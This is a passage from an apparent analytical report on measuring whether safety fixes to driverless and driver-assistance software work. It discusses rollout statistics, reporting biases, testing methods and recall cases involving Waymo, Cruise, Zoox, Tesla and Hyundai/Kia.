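Both groups drive in the same weather, traffic and school term, and because assignment is random, they differ at the start only by chance. Without random assignment, an analyst has to adjust for every difference that matters, and even a manufacturer may lack the data to do so. Tesla's *Article 39*, which describes studies of its supervised driving system, acknowledges that its fleet-wide comparisons do not control for weather, traffic density or time of day.

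Even with random order, we must still assume that updating one vehicle does not affect incidents involving another. This assumption would fail if, for example, updated cars passed warnings about stopped buses to the rest of the fleet.

*An architecture for enabling A/B experiments in automotive embedded software* (2021) studied three large manufacturers and noted that such online experiments were not common in the car industry. Liu and colleagues list the obstacles, including small fleets, safety rules and the need for drivers' consent. *Size matters?* (Liu and Mattos, 2021) partly addresses the problem of small fleets with a method for choosing well-balanced groups even when few vehicles are available. Balanced groups make a small trial fairer, but they do not increase the number of incidents available to count.

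Delaying a safety fix also puts people at risk. Suppose the invented fleet meets 10,000 school buses a week and the company withholds the update from half of it for four weeks. Each half has 20,000 encounters, so the half without the update should have about 6 violations and the half with it about 1.5. The delay causes four or five extra violations, and the trial will probably be inconclusive, since even a split of 6 to 1 gives a p-value of 0.125. Such a weak test would hardly justify withholding a promising fix that could protect children.

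But companies often stage their rollouts anyway, to catch new faults before every vehicle has them. Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus fix. Companies should routinely randomise the order in which vehicles get a fix during a planned rollout, since this doesn't make the rollout longer overall.

### What a rollout showed for Hyundai and Kia

A rollout can provide evidence even when its order is not random, if someone records which vehicles have the update. The best published example is an update to prevent car theft. Many older Hyundais and Kias lacked a standard anti-theft device, and videos on social media showed people how to steal them. In February 2023 the companies began offering software that lets a locked car start only with a key in the ignition. The update is conventional software, but measuring its effect poses the same problem as it would for AI.

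Hyundai and Kia told HLDI which cars were eligible and when each one received the upgrade. HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) compared insurance claims for cars with and without it during 2023 and 2024. HLDI used Poisson regression, which estimates the rate ratio while holding other recorded factors constant:

ln(claims ÷ insured time) = baseline + month + state + model + driver's age + … + b × upgraded

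For theft claims on Hyundais, b was −0.6175, and raising e to that power gives a rate ratio of 0.54, or a 46 percent reduction (95 percent interval 45 to 47 percent). For the two makes together, theft claims were 46 percent lower on upgraded cars, and thefts of the whole vehicle were 52 percent lower. An evaluation that counted only thefts would have missed that vandalism claims were 50 percent higher on upgraded cars, possibly because thieves damaged cars they tried and failed to steal.

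The narrow interval makes the result look more certain than it is. A year earlier, HLDI's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2024) used only the 2023 claims and found a 55 percent reduction for Hyundais, far outside the later interval. A confidence interval accounts for random variation but not for a change in the effect. During 2024, thefts fell for both groups of cars, and the gap between them narrowed.

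The main assumption is that upgraded cars would otherwise have had the same theft rate as similar cars without the upgrade. Owners who bothered to get the upgrade may also have parked more carefully, which would exaggerate its effect. The comparison would also overstate the benefit if thieves who failed to steal an upgraded car took one without the upgrade instead. It would understate the benefit if thieves gave up on Hyundais altogether because so many had the upgrade. HLDI thinks some thieves were probably deterred from trying either kind of car.

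Even so, the comparison is much better evidence than the totals. By December 2024, theft claims on eligible Hyundais had fallen 71 percent from their mid-2023 peak, but no state had the upgrade on more than 73 percent of the eligible Hyundais still insured. If the upgrade cut claims by 46 percent on the cars that had it, and its effect was similar everywhere, it could have directly reduced claims on all eligible Hyundais by at most about 34 percent (0.73 × 0.46). Crediting it with the whole 71 percent would overstate its effect at least twofold, unless deterrence of thieves explains the rest.

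### Why deaths need so much more exposure

Theft claims are common enough to give precise estimates, but deaths are not. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US death rate in 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 273 million miles (3 ÷ 1.10 × 100 million) without a death to show that its rate was below that average. To show that its rate was less than half the average, it would need about 545 million.

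A before-and-after comparison needs far more data. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a remedy that halves the death rate, it needs about 49 deaths in the earlier period. At the national rate, that many deaths would occur over 4.5 billion miles, and the later period must be as long. If 3,000 cars each drive an assumed 50,000 miles a year, each period would last about 30 years. Detecting the same improvement in school-bus violations takes 163,000 encounters in each period, or about 16 weeks at 10,000 encounters a week.

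Serious injuries fall in between. If one violation in 100 seriously injured someone, an analyst would need 100 times as many encounters, about 16 million in each period, to detect a halving of injuries.

These figures are still optimistic for deaths, because the national rate includes deaths of every kind, and a single software defect causes only a fraction of a fleet's deaths. The fewer deaths the defect causes, the more miles are needed to detect the effect of fixing it. The national rate also fell by about 8 percent in 2025, from 1.19 in 2024, so a fleet whose death rate fell by 8 percent that year only matched the national trend.

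### Updating a judgement about rare harms

Regulators cannot wait 30 years, so they have to combine sparse data on harm with other evidence. Bayesian updating is a formal way to do this. In its simplest form:

odds after the data = odds before the data × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the data are if the remedy works, divided by how probable they are if it does not. Suppose that without the remedy, a fleet would have had an average of two serious injuries in the months since the update, but it had none. If the remedy does nothing, the chance of seeing no injuries is 13.5 percent. If it prevents 75 percent of injuries, the expected number falls to 0.5 and the chance of seeing none is 60.7 percent. The likelihood ratio is 60.7 ÷ 13.5, or about 4.5.

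A regulator who thought these two possibilities equally likely should now be 82 percent confident that the remedy works. One who started at 10 percent should now be at 33 percent. If there had been one injury, the likelihood ratio would have been only 1.1, and the first regulator's confidence would have risen from 50 to 53 percent.

An analyst can also consider a range of possible rates instead of choosing between two. A convenient way to do this is to treat the earlier belief as if it were data. For example, engineering tests might suggest a rate of about 1 violation per 10,000 encounters, and the analyst might give them the same weight as 2 violations observed in 20,000 encounters. If 3 actual violations then occur in 40,000 encounters, the new estimate is (2 + 3) ÷ (20,000 + 40,000), or about 0.83 per 10,000.

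The method depends on a fair starting belief. Liu and colleagues count its use of prior knowledge as an advantage because a stronger starting belief reduces the data needed, and with enough data the starting belief hardly matters. But deaths and serious injuries seldom provide enough data, so a company that starts out confident in its fix will usually remain confident. A company using this method should publish its starting belief before releasing the update, and show what a sceptic would conclude from the same data.

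## What else can change the incident count after a fix?

An incident count can fall after a fix that did nothing, or rise after one that worked, because people may start recording incidents differently, the vehicles may encounter the hazard more or less often, or another change may affect the driving. The count is most misleading when a restriction keeps vehicles away from the hazard altogether. In May 2026 Waymo took its cars off freeways because they had been driving into construction zones. That stopped the incidents, but in the autumn, after the cars had returned with new software, they were entering closed lanes again.

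### What the records include and leave out

Every source of incident data misses some incidents. This does not distort the rate ratio if the source misses the same share before and after the fix, though a smaller count makes the ratio less certain. The ratio goes wrong when the share changes:

recorded rate ratio = true rate ratio × (share recorded after ÷ share recorded before)

Suppose a fix prevents a third of school-bus violations, but the district adds cameras at the same time and so records 60 percent of violations instead of 40 percent. The ratio of recorded violations after the fix to those before it is 0.67 × (60 ÷ 40), or about 1, so the fix appears to have done nothing.

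| Source | What it leaves out | What can change the share it records |
|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order reports | Incidents without a crash, and crashes below the reporting thresholds | New thresholds |
| Complaints to NHTSA | Incidents that nobody noticed or bothered to report | Publicity |
| Company telemetry | Events that the car does not detect or cannot transmit | New detection software, or a change in how severe crashes are |
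| Police reports and citations | Many minor crashes, and offences that no officer saw | New powers or policies |
| Insurance claims | Near misses, and damage too cheap to claim for | Repair prices and policy terms |
| School-bus cameras | Buses without cameras, and footage that nobody reviews | More cameras or more thorough review |

The Standing General Order covers only crashes. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries occurred when its cars entered closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Crash reports would therefore not show whether a fix to that behaviour worked.

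NHTSA also raised the order's thresholds in June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a driverless car's crash if the only harm was property damage under $1,000. For driver assistance systems, they no longer have to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. An update released that spring might seem to have prevented crashes that companies had stopped reporting. To avoid this error, an analyst can apply the new thresholds to the earlier crashes too, if the reports contain enough detail.

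Telemetry, the data that vehicles send to their manufacturer, also misses some crashes. In its Autopilot investigation, EA22002, NHTSA found that Tesla largely received crash data only when an airbag, seat-belt pretensioner or similar explosive device had gone off. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes, according to NHTSA.

NHTSA calculated the 18 percent figure from 2021 data on US crashes in general, not from Tesla's records, so it does not show what share of Tesla crashes the company knew about. That share could be higher, because devices other than airbags also trigger a report. It could also be lower, because the car needs a mobile signal and an undamaged antenna to send a report, and because many minor crashes never reach the police. To measure the share, someone would have to match Tesla's logs with police and insurance records for the same cars.

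Counting only crashes with airbag deployments can also make a fix look better at preventing crashes than it is. Suppose that cars brake earlier after an update. They still crash 100 times, but the airbags go off in 15 of those crashes instead of 30. The crash count from telemetry would halve, even though the cars crashed just as often. The update would still have made people safer, because the crashes were less severe.

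A change in the source of reports can substantially change the incident count. When NHTSA examined Autopilot, it reviewed 446 crashes from early 2018 to August 2022, about eight a month, and 510 from the following year, more than 40 a month. NHTSA collected the second group differently, through the Standing General Order, and there were more Teslas on the road, so the jump is not evidence that Autopilot became five times as dangerous.

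The mix of crashes also changed. Loss-of-traction crashes made up 21 percent of crashes of the three main types in the first group and 43 percent in the second. So an analyst who judged the Autopilot recall against only the last of those years would start from a very different baseline than one who used all the data.

### How publicity changes the count

Complaints are especially sensitive to publicity. When people read about a recall, some recognise an experience they had dismissed at the time and decide to report it. Anyone can file a complaint with NHTSA, whether or not they own the vehicle. The agency received 75,267 complaints in 2019, of which 32,482 raised issues that needed further review.

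Suppose a defect causes 400 incidents a month and owners report one in 20, so NHTSA receives 20 complaints. The fix halves the incidents to 200, but news of the recall leads owners to report one in eight. NHTSA now receives 25 complaints a month, and the fix appears to have made things worse.

Publicity can also make a fix look more effective than it was, as may have happened with Tesla's phantom-braking updates. Complaints can peak when newspapers cover an investigation and then decline as people lose interest, even if the update did nothing.

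One check is to sort complaints by the date of the incident, not the date of the complaint. If many complaints filed after a recall describe incidents from before it, publicity is probably inflating the count. Another check is to compare complaints with a source that publicity hardly affects, such as insurance claims. If complaints rise while claims for the same kind of damage fall, the claims are probably the more reliable measure.

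Legal changes can similarly affect police records. California's new rules for driverless cars allow police to cite them, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026). Citations there could rise after an update even if the cars commit fewer offences. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that the rules also require more data on system failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking and miles driven. The mileage data will make rates easier to calculate, but counts from before and after the rules changed will not be comparable.

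### When the cars stop encountering the hazard

Restrictions on where or when cars drive can protect people immediately, and Waymo was right to use them for two dangerous defects in 2026. But a car that stays away from a hazard provides no evidence of how well it would handle it. If a fleet encounters no freeway construction zones, it also enters none, so its rate of entries per encounter is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

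The first freeway incidents were in Phoenix, where six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones on 11 and 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures to improve how the cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes under construction.

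Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 driving systems. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) lists the restriction as an interim measure while Waymo developed new software. Waymo began installing that software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

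Ordinary service seems to have returned later. Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) reported on 30 July that Waymo was resuming freeway operations after a two-month pause. The recall report gives no mileage, so it is unclear how much the cars drove on freeways in the preceding five weeks. An analyst who started counting incidents on 25 June might credit the software for a low count in weeks when the cars had few chances to fail.

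The new software did not solve the problem. Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that Waymo recorded eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates an entry by three cars on US Route 101 to 5 November, so the incidents involving those cars are probably among the eight.

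California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway driving in its other markets. On 19 November it filed another recall, 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles. As before, the remedy is under development and the cars are staying off freeways in the meantime.

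The counts do not show whether the June software helped. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days to 18 May and 11 incidents in the 40 days to 9 November. But it had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, so its spring rate per freeway mile was probably higher than the count suggests. By autumn it had more cars, and *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas with freeway driving, compared with the four where Waymo had announced a pause in May. "Closed lanes" may also be a broader category than "construction zones". The rate per construction zone encountered could therefore have fallen substantially, though the remaining danger was still serious enough for California to intervene.

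Another weakness of restrictions is that they may depend on predicting the hazard. On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit but drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo barred its cars from more of the times and places where they were likely to meet floods. This was an interim remedy. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA listed the remedy itself as "not supplied" and required Waymo to amend its report.

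A month later, a storm flooded streets in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued a flash-flood alert, and an unoccupied Waymo car got stuck. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company then suspended service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. It had already suspended service in San Antonio, where floodwater had swept a car into a creek.

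Waymo resumed service in Atlanta later in May (AJC, 2026). Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called this premature and said companies should first have to demonstrate safe performance in bad weather. The days without service could not provide that evidence, because the cars were parked and not exposed to flooded roads.

*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that in November several Waymo cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams. Five days later, Waymo suspended Bay Area service before the next storms arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). If no car drove into a flood that week, it was because Waymo acted on the weather forecast rather than because of a software fix.

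A restriction needs to be evaluated separately from the software. One useful measure is the share of past incidents it would have prevented. A complete list of planned closures might have kept the six cars in Phoenix out of the construction zones even if their driving had not improved. Alerts from the National Weather Service would not have helped in Atlanta.

An evaluation should also consider whether a restriction moves risk elsewhere. Passengers who cannot get a driverless taxi may drive themselves through the same storm, and cars that avoid freeways travel on streets with more pedestrians. A restriction also makes it slower to collect evidence about the final remedy. Smith, the legal scholar, told Transport Topics that Waymo needed data on flooded roads and would probably have to get it through a lot of driving, or supervised manual driving.

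### Other changes that coincide with a fix

Fleet growth makes a fix look less effective in a raw incident count. Judging by its recalls, Waymo's driverless fleet appears to have grown by about 18 percent between April and November 2026, from 3,791 vehicles to 4,488. Dividing incidents by exposure removes this bias, but expansion into new cities can create another.

Expanding into cities where violations are rarer can make a useless fix look effective. Suppose a fleet has 10 violations in 10,000 school-bus encounters in its first city, both before and after a fix that does nothing. After the fix, it also enters a city with wider roads and has 3 violations in 30,000 encounters there. The combined rate falls from 10 per 10,000 encounters to 3.25, so the fix appears to have prevented about two thirds of violations. Waymo operated in 11 cities in May, according to Transport Topics, and in 15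 metropolitan areas by mid-November, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Any evaluation of its 2026 updates should therefore compare violation rates before and after each update within the same city.

School terms and weather can bias the result in either direction. A school-bus fix released in late May will seem to work all summer, and one released in August will seem to fail as soon as term starts. The best check is to measure incidents per encounter with a school bus or flooded road, rather than per mile or month. Without those counts, comparing the same months in different years removes much of the seasonal effect, although a new fleet may have no data from an earlier year.

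A change in routes can also affect the incident count, and is harder to notice. On 6 November, Waymo finished a separate update to improve how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic at intersections. Within two weeks its cars had stopped using freeways, so they probably drove through more intersections on each trip. They probably also met more school buses, just as NHTSA was beginning its recall query. A rise in incidents involving traffic police or school buses in late November would therefore be weak evidence that the software had got worse. If new routes avoid the hazard instead, incidents can fall even when the software hasn't improved. An analyst can check for both effects by comparing incidents per encounter on stretches of road that the cars used throughout.

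Other changes in the same release can make a fix look more or less effective than it is. Waymo's June remedy for construction zones combined better recognition, lower speeds in suspected zones, operational measures to avoid planned closures and more help from remote assistants. Its school-bus release also contained several changes. If incidents fell mainly because of the operational measures, the cars could still fail when a road crew closed a lane without notice. To separate the effects, Waymo could introduce the parts on different dates. It could also record whether a planned-closure list, the car's own recognition or a remote assistant kept each car out of a zone.

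Differences between cars updated early and cars updated late can make a fix look better than it is, even when the company owns the cars. Waymo doesn't have to wait for customers to install an update, but it would create this bias if it updated its quietest depots first. Comparing the two groups' incident rates from before either had the update is a way to check for this, as it is with private owners.

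Drivers may also learn to satisfy a warning system without watching the road more, as in the IIHS study of new Autopilot users. This can make a fix look better than it is. Analysts should break down results by weeks since each driver received the update to see whether any benefit fades.

Regression to the mean is the tendency of an unusually high count to be followed by a more ordinary one. It almost always makes a fix look better than it is, because companies tend to act after a bad month. Suppose a fleet operates in 100 cities that each average four incidents a month, and the company releases a local fix in any city that has eight or more in a month. By chance alone, about five cities will reach that threshold in any month, with an average of 8.7 incidents. The next month, those cities will average about four again. Together, the fixes will seem to have prevented more than half of the incidents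 even if none works.

The usual check is a long baseline, with dates chosen without regard to the cluster that prompted the fix. A more cautious check is to leave that cluster out. In the construction-zone case, this would remove the seven entries of 18 May and leave only six, too few for a precise comparison.

### What to settle before the results arrive

The Atlanta storm shows why a company should define an incident before it starts counting. AJC (2026) reports that, according to Waymo, only one vehicle needed recovery and "a handful" of others were delayed. But one passenger, a videographer for the newspaper, got stuck three times on a single trip, and customer service agents had to reverse the car out twice. Depending on the definition, that trip could count as three incidents, one or none. A company that counted every stuck car before a fix and only recoveries after it would report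 an improvement even if the fix had changed nothing.

The construction-zone entries raise the same problem. Waymo listed 13, which happened on three dates, and the AI Incident Database (2026) filed them all as one incident. That is reasonable for a catalogue, but an evaluation needs a consistent unit that reflects the danger. Counting each car that enters a zone makes sense, as long as the analyst does not treat seven entries on one day as seven independent failures.

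It is often better to count incidents under both a narrow and a broad definition. Waymo's flood recall concerned cars that detected water on faster roads and slowed down but failed to stop. The videographer said that the car drove into one flooded road at normal speed, so it may not have detected the water at all. A narrow definition would exclude that event and help to show whether Waymo had repaired the fault it described, while a broad definition would include every car that drove into deep water and show whether passengers were safer.

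Companies should also log the software version for every encounter with the hazard, not just for incidents. The version number alone isn't always enough. Waymo's interim flood remedy changed maps and operating limits, so the log should record those too, along with any involvement by a remote assistant.

Evaluators can also track a type of incident that the fix should not affect. Suppose that after a school-bus update, violations fall from 30 to 12 with equal exposure, while the same cars' red-light violations fall from 60 to 36. The update should not have affected red-light violations, so something else probably reduced them by 40 percent. If it reduced school-bus violations by the same percentage, there would have been 18 without the update. The update's own rate ratio is therefore 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67, which means that it prevented about a third of the school-bus violations that would otherwise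 have occurred.

The comparison incidents should come from the same kind of records and must not have had a fix of their own. Loss-of-traction crashes might have been a suitable comparison for the Autopilot recall if Tesla had not separately released its hydroplaning update.

Someone also has to decide which incidents count, and those decisions can be biased even when the definition is good. In its Autopilot investigation, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes, of which it classed 131 as indeterminate and attributed 165 to another vehicle. The indeterminate crashes outnumbered the 111 steering-override crashes that helped justify the recall.

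Suppose a company has 20 clear incidents and 10 doubtful ones both before and after a fix, with equal exposure. If its staff count the doubtful ones before the fix but not afterwards, incidents will seem to fall by a third. Even honest staff may judge doubtful cases this way if they expect the fix to work.

Outside reviewers would reduce this risk if they did not know whether each incident happened before or after the fix. At least two should classify each incident separately, and the company should publish how often they disagreed. The reviewers also need the original recordings. For the later 510 crashes, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and data logs for only some of the crashes. Where these were missing, it used Tesla's description of what material existed to decide how confident to be in its own classification. That was sensible given the incomplete evidence,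 but it could not correct a misleading account.

### Is it ethical to leave some vehicles on defective software?

Withholding a finished fix from some vehicles to create a comparison group exposes people to a known danger. Many of them, such as children getting off a school bus, never agreed to take part. Medical researchers usually consider a randomised trial ethical only when experts are genuinely unsure which treatment is better, and a company that has just announced a solution can hardly say it is unsure. US law also requires manufacturers to remedy a defect within a reasonable time.

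A staged rollout creates a comparison group anyway, because some vehicles still have the old software while the update is going out, whether or not anybody studies them. Comparing the two groups puts nobody at additional risk, and it may reveal early that the fix does not work. Whether a fix works is also less certain than company announcements suggest, as Waymo's return to the freeways showed.

This reply works only for a delay that would have happened without the study. A company that wants better data will be tempted to extend the rollout, so it should first set the schedule on safety grounds. Someone not responsible for the study should have the power to speed up the rollout if the updated vehicles are clearly safer, or to stop it if they are more dangerous. Vehicles that face a much greater hazard, such as those that regularly drive past schools, should get the fix first. The company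 can still randomise the order for the rest.

For the most severe dangers, a company should restrict the vehicles that are waiting for the fix, even though they can then no longer serve as a baseline for the updated ones. Waymo did this in June 2026. Its cars were off the freeways for most of the two-week rollout, so those without the new software could not endanger road crews. This lost little evidence, because at the rate seen that autumn, the whole fleet would have had about four incidents in two weeks, too few to judge the software.

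Waymo could have learned more from the return to freeways by starting with a few cars with safety drivers and counting the construction zones they encountered. It could then have expanded only when the cars' record was good enough to rule out the old failure rate.

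## What can tests show before the road data arrive?

Tests can show that new software no longer fails in a situation where the old software did. A developer can get this result within days, without putting anyone on the road at risk. But tests cannot show how often the situation arises in traffic or what the cars will do in situations nobody thought to test.

Outsiders usually have to take the results on trust. Between 2023 and 2026, the robotaxi companies Waymo, Zoox and the now-defunct Cruise filed at least ten recall reports on driving software without stating in any of them how many tests the new version had passed.

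### Making the old software fail first

A developer can choose from several kinds of test, and a careful one will use them all:

| Test | What the developer puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | The old software and the scene in which it failed | Whether it fails again, and how often |
| Replay | The new software and recordings of past incidents | What the new software would have done |
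| Simulation | The new software and a computer model of the scene, with speeds, positions and weather varied | The conditions under which the car still fails |
| Track test | A real car with the new software, and dummies or hired vehicles | Whether the sensors, software and brakes work together |
| Regression test | Both versions and a large collection of other scenes | Anything the new version does worse |

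Engineers should first reproduce the failure on the old software, because a test that the old software also passes cannot show that the new software is better. In the first section's invented example, a company's cars cut off a cyclist in 2 of every 10,000 turns, so 100 clean runs were almost no evidence that the fix worked. Suppose the company's engineers find that the old software fails eight times in ten when an electric bicycle approaches at 28 kilometres an hour in low sun. An unrepaired car would pass ten such runs in a row about once in ten million attempts, so ten clean runs with the new software would be strong evidence that the fix works under those conditions. NHTSA made the same kind of comparison when it covered the cabin cameras of Teslas with and without the Autopilot remedy.

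Some failures happen only under very specific conditions. In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that had to coincide: the pole stood within the road and the map showed no hard edge around it; the software had given it a low "damage score"; it was in the car's intended path; and there was nothing else nearby that the car would avoid. Engineers can build a test from this list, then remove one condition at a time to check that each matters.

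Eight days after the crash, Waymo began installing a software update it called "fully-validated", and it also corrected its maps. In *The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), the safety engineer Philip Koopman called the map change a workaround and asked how the low damage score had got through reviews, simulation and road testing. He suspected that the car would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble and that the fault appeared only when it pulled over. If so, tests of ordinary driving would have missed the fault.

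The two remedies also complicate testing. A car with both might avoid the pole because of the new map, even if the software still underrates poles. Waymo could have ruled this out by running the new software with the old map, but its report does not mention such a test.

### Why a replay can mislead

Replay tests the new software on real events at little expense, but the other road users in a recording do not react to the new software. Suppose the old software turned across a bicycle lane and the cyclist braked to a stop. In the replay, the new software waits, but the recorded cyclist brakes anyway. The car can then turn safely in front of the stationary bicycle, so the replay shows no conflict. On the street, the cyclist would have kept coming, and the replay does not show whether the car would have kept waiting.

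The error can also go the other way. If the new software brakes hard, a recorded van behind the car will follow its old path and drive through the car. Engineers may dismiss this as a flaw in the replay and so overlook a real risk of rear-end crashes.

Camera recordings also show the street only from where the old software put the car. Once the new software brakes or steers differently, the images no longer match the car's position. Developers can avoid this by giving the software a list of the objects in the scene instead of the images, but then the replay doesn't test whether the car can detect those objects or recognise, for example, a school bus's flashing lights.

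Simulated road users who react to the car solve part of the problem, but the result then depends on how realistically they react. For example, a simulated cyclist who always brakes in time will make almost any software look safe.

### Test cases the engineers have not seen

Even a perfectly realistic replay can make a fix look better than it is if the engineers adjusted the software until it handled those same recordings. The standard protection is to withhold some recordings from them. Suppose the invented company has recordings of 40 cut-offs, gives the engineers 30 and withholds ten. If the new software handles all 30 correctly but only six of the ten, the engineers have partly fitted it to the recordings they had.

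The company needs to divide the cases by event, keeping all recordings of the same event together. For example, seven Waymo cars drove between cones in the Bay Area on a single day. If some of those recordings went to the engineers and the rest into the locked set, the locked cases would be close copies of ones the engineers had already seen. The company can also use the locked set only once, and needs new cases after the engineers have studied and corrected its failures.

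Ten cases are also too few for much confidence. Software that fails one fresh case in four would pass all ten about 6 percent of the time. With 60 cases, software that fails one in 20 would pass them all about 5 percent of the time.

Often there are not that many real incidents. In June 2026, a Zoox robotaxi drove into the scene of a fire because heavy smoke hid it. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), this was the only such event the company had experienced. Zoox released an update less than four weeks later and gave no test results. With only one recording, none can be held back for testing, so someone has to create the fresh cases. This should be someone who did not work on the fix, because the engineers who wrote it will tend to think of situations it already handles.

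Fresh cases should also come from places and circumstances unlike those of the first incidents. Waymo's cars had missed ramp closure signs in Phoenix a month before they drove between the Bay Area cones. Someone writing tests based only on the Phoenix events would have had no reason to include the cones.

### Simulation, track and regression tests

Simulation is most useful for finding the conditions under which a failure occurs. On 8 April 2025, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), the software could predict with too much confidence that a car creeping out of a driveway would continue into the robotaxi's lane. In this case, the car stopped. Within two days, Zoox had concluded from simulation and analysis that the failure would occur only above 40 mph. It resumed service in areas with lower speeds,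 tested an update in simulation and on cars with safety drivers, and finished installing it by 17 April.

The 40 mph limit was a valuable result because it let Zoox restrict only the dangerous routes. Its reliability depends on what else Zoox varied in the simulations, such as how far the other car crept forward or how suddenly it stopped. Zoox did not publish this or the number of runs.

Track tests are slower, but they use real sensors. A month after the Las Vegas crash, an e-scooter rider hit a stopped Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) reports that at less than 0.5 metres a second, the software could lose track of a person lying in certain places next to the vehicle. Zoox tested its update in simulation, on robotaxis and on converted test cars. Testing on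 both types of vehicle makes sense because what a sensor can detect on the ground nearby depends on the vehicle's shape and where the sensor is mounted.

A track test can still be too easy. Dummies move predictably, and a team that can stage only a few dozen runs a day will leave out most combinations of light, speed and position.

Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that used to work. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared when a new release changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. Cruise had a similar problem in 2023, when one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traces the fault to a software release ten weeks earlier. If the front half of a bus disappeared behind the rear half, the software could assume that the whole bus was still moving. Cruise released a fix two days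 after the crash and determined that the scenario would not recur, but it did not finish its investigation, including its evaluation of the fix, until four days after releasing it. Releasing a fix this quickly is understandable when a fault is dangerous, but it leaves little time to look for new faults.

The measure used in a regression test also matters. *PE22014 Close Resume* (2024) reports that NHTSA examined 7,632 cases of hard braking by Cruise's cars. A computer can find these cases easily because they are defined by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration. But the count includes necessary braking, so an update could lower it by reducing needless stops or by making the cars stop less often for pedestrians. NHTSA closed the investigation partly because Cruise had presented data showing less hard braking after its updates, but neither NHTSA nor Cruise published the rates.

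### What Cruise claimed after a pedestrian was dragged

The most specific test result in these recalls concerns a single collision. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit the pedestrian and stopped. Its software had classified the impact as a side collision, so the car then tried to pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that with the updated software, the car "would have remained stationary".

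Cruise did not explain how it established this, but a replay can test it fairly well. The outcome depended on one decision made after the car had stopped, so the reactions of other road users matter less than they would at a busy junction. But the claim covers only one event. It doesn't establish whether the car would also stay put if the person were lying in a different position, or whether it might now stay in a fast lane after a minor bump when it ought to pull over.

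After three weeks of running simulations and reviewing past driving data, Cruise estimated that with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It published no equivalent estimate for the new software.

At such low rates, road data would have taken a long time to test the remedy. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without a recurrence to show that the rate had fallen at all. Waymo drove about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA's *PE25013 Open Resume*, and at that pace the test would take between 15 weeks and nearly three years. Cruise had only 950 driverless systems and had already taken them off the road.

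The update never went through that test. Cruise installed it on cars with safety drivers and planned to add it to the driverless fleet before resuming service, but the company later ceased operations. When NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2025, it repeated Cruise's claim about the October collision and noted that no version of the software was still in use on public roads (*PE23018 Close Resume*, 2025). It did not report any test of its own.

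### Did Waymo's cars stop hitting gates and chains?

Waymo's cars continued to hit gates and chains after the company had updated the software on its whole fleet. Waymo reported in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) that the new release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions. It installed the release on every car between 7 November and 26 December 2024. The report covers 16 collisions from before or during that rollout, none of which injured anyone, but does not state how large the reduction was or how Waymo measured it.

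Crash reports that Waymo submitted to NHTSA describe at least 11 more collisions between April 2025 and June 2026. Six were with chains and five with gates or barrier arms, all at 8 mph or less and without reported injuries. NHTSA's *Report 30270-10631* (2025) and *Report 30270-11297* (2025) describe cars hitting chains across parking lot entrances in Tempe and Phoenix in April 2025. *Report 30270-10561* (2025) describes a collision with a gate arm in Atlanta the same month. All three happened before Waymo filed its recall on 12 May, but the latest collision listed in the recall report is from 11 December 2024.

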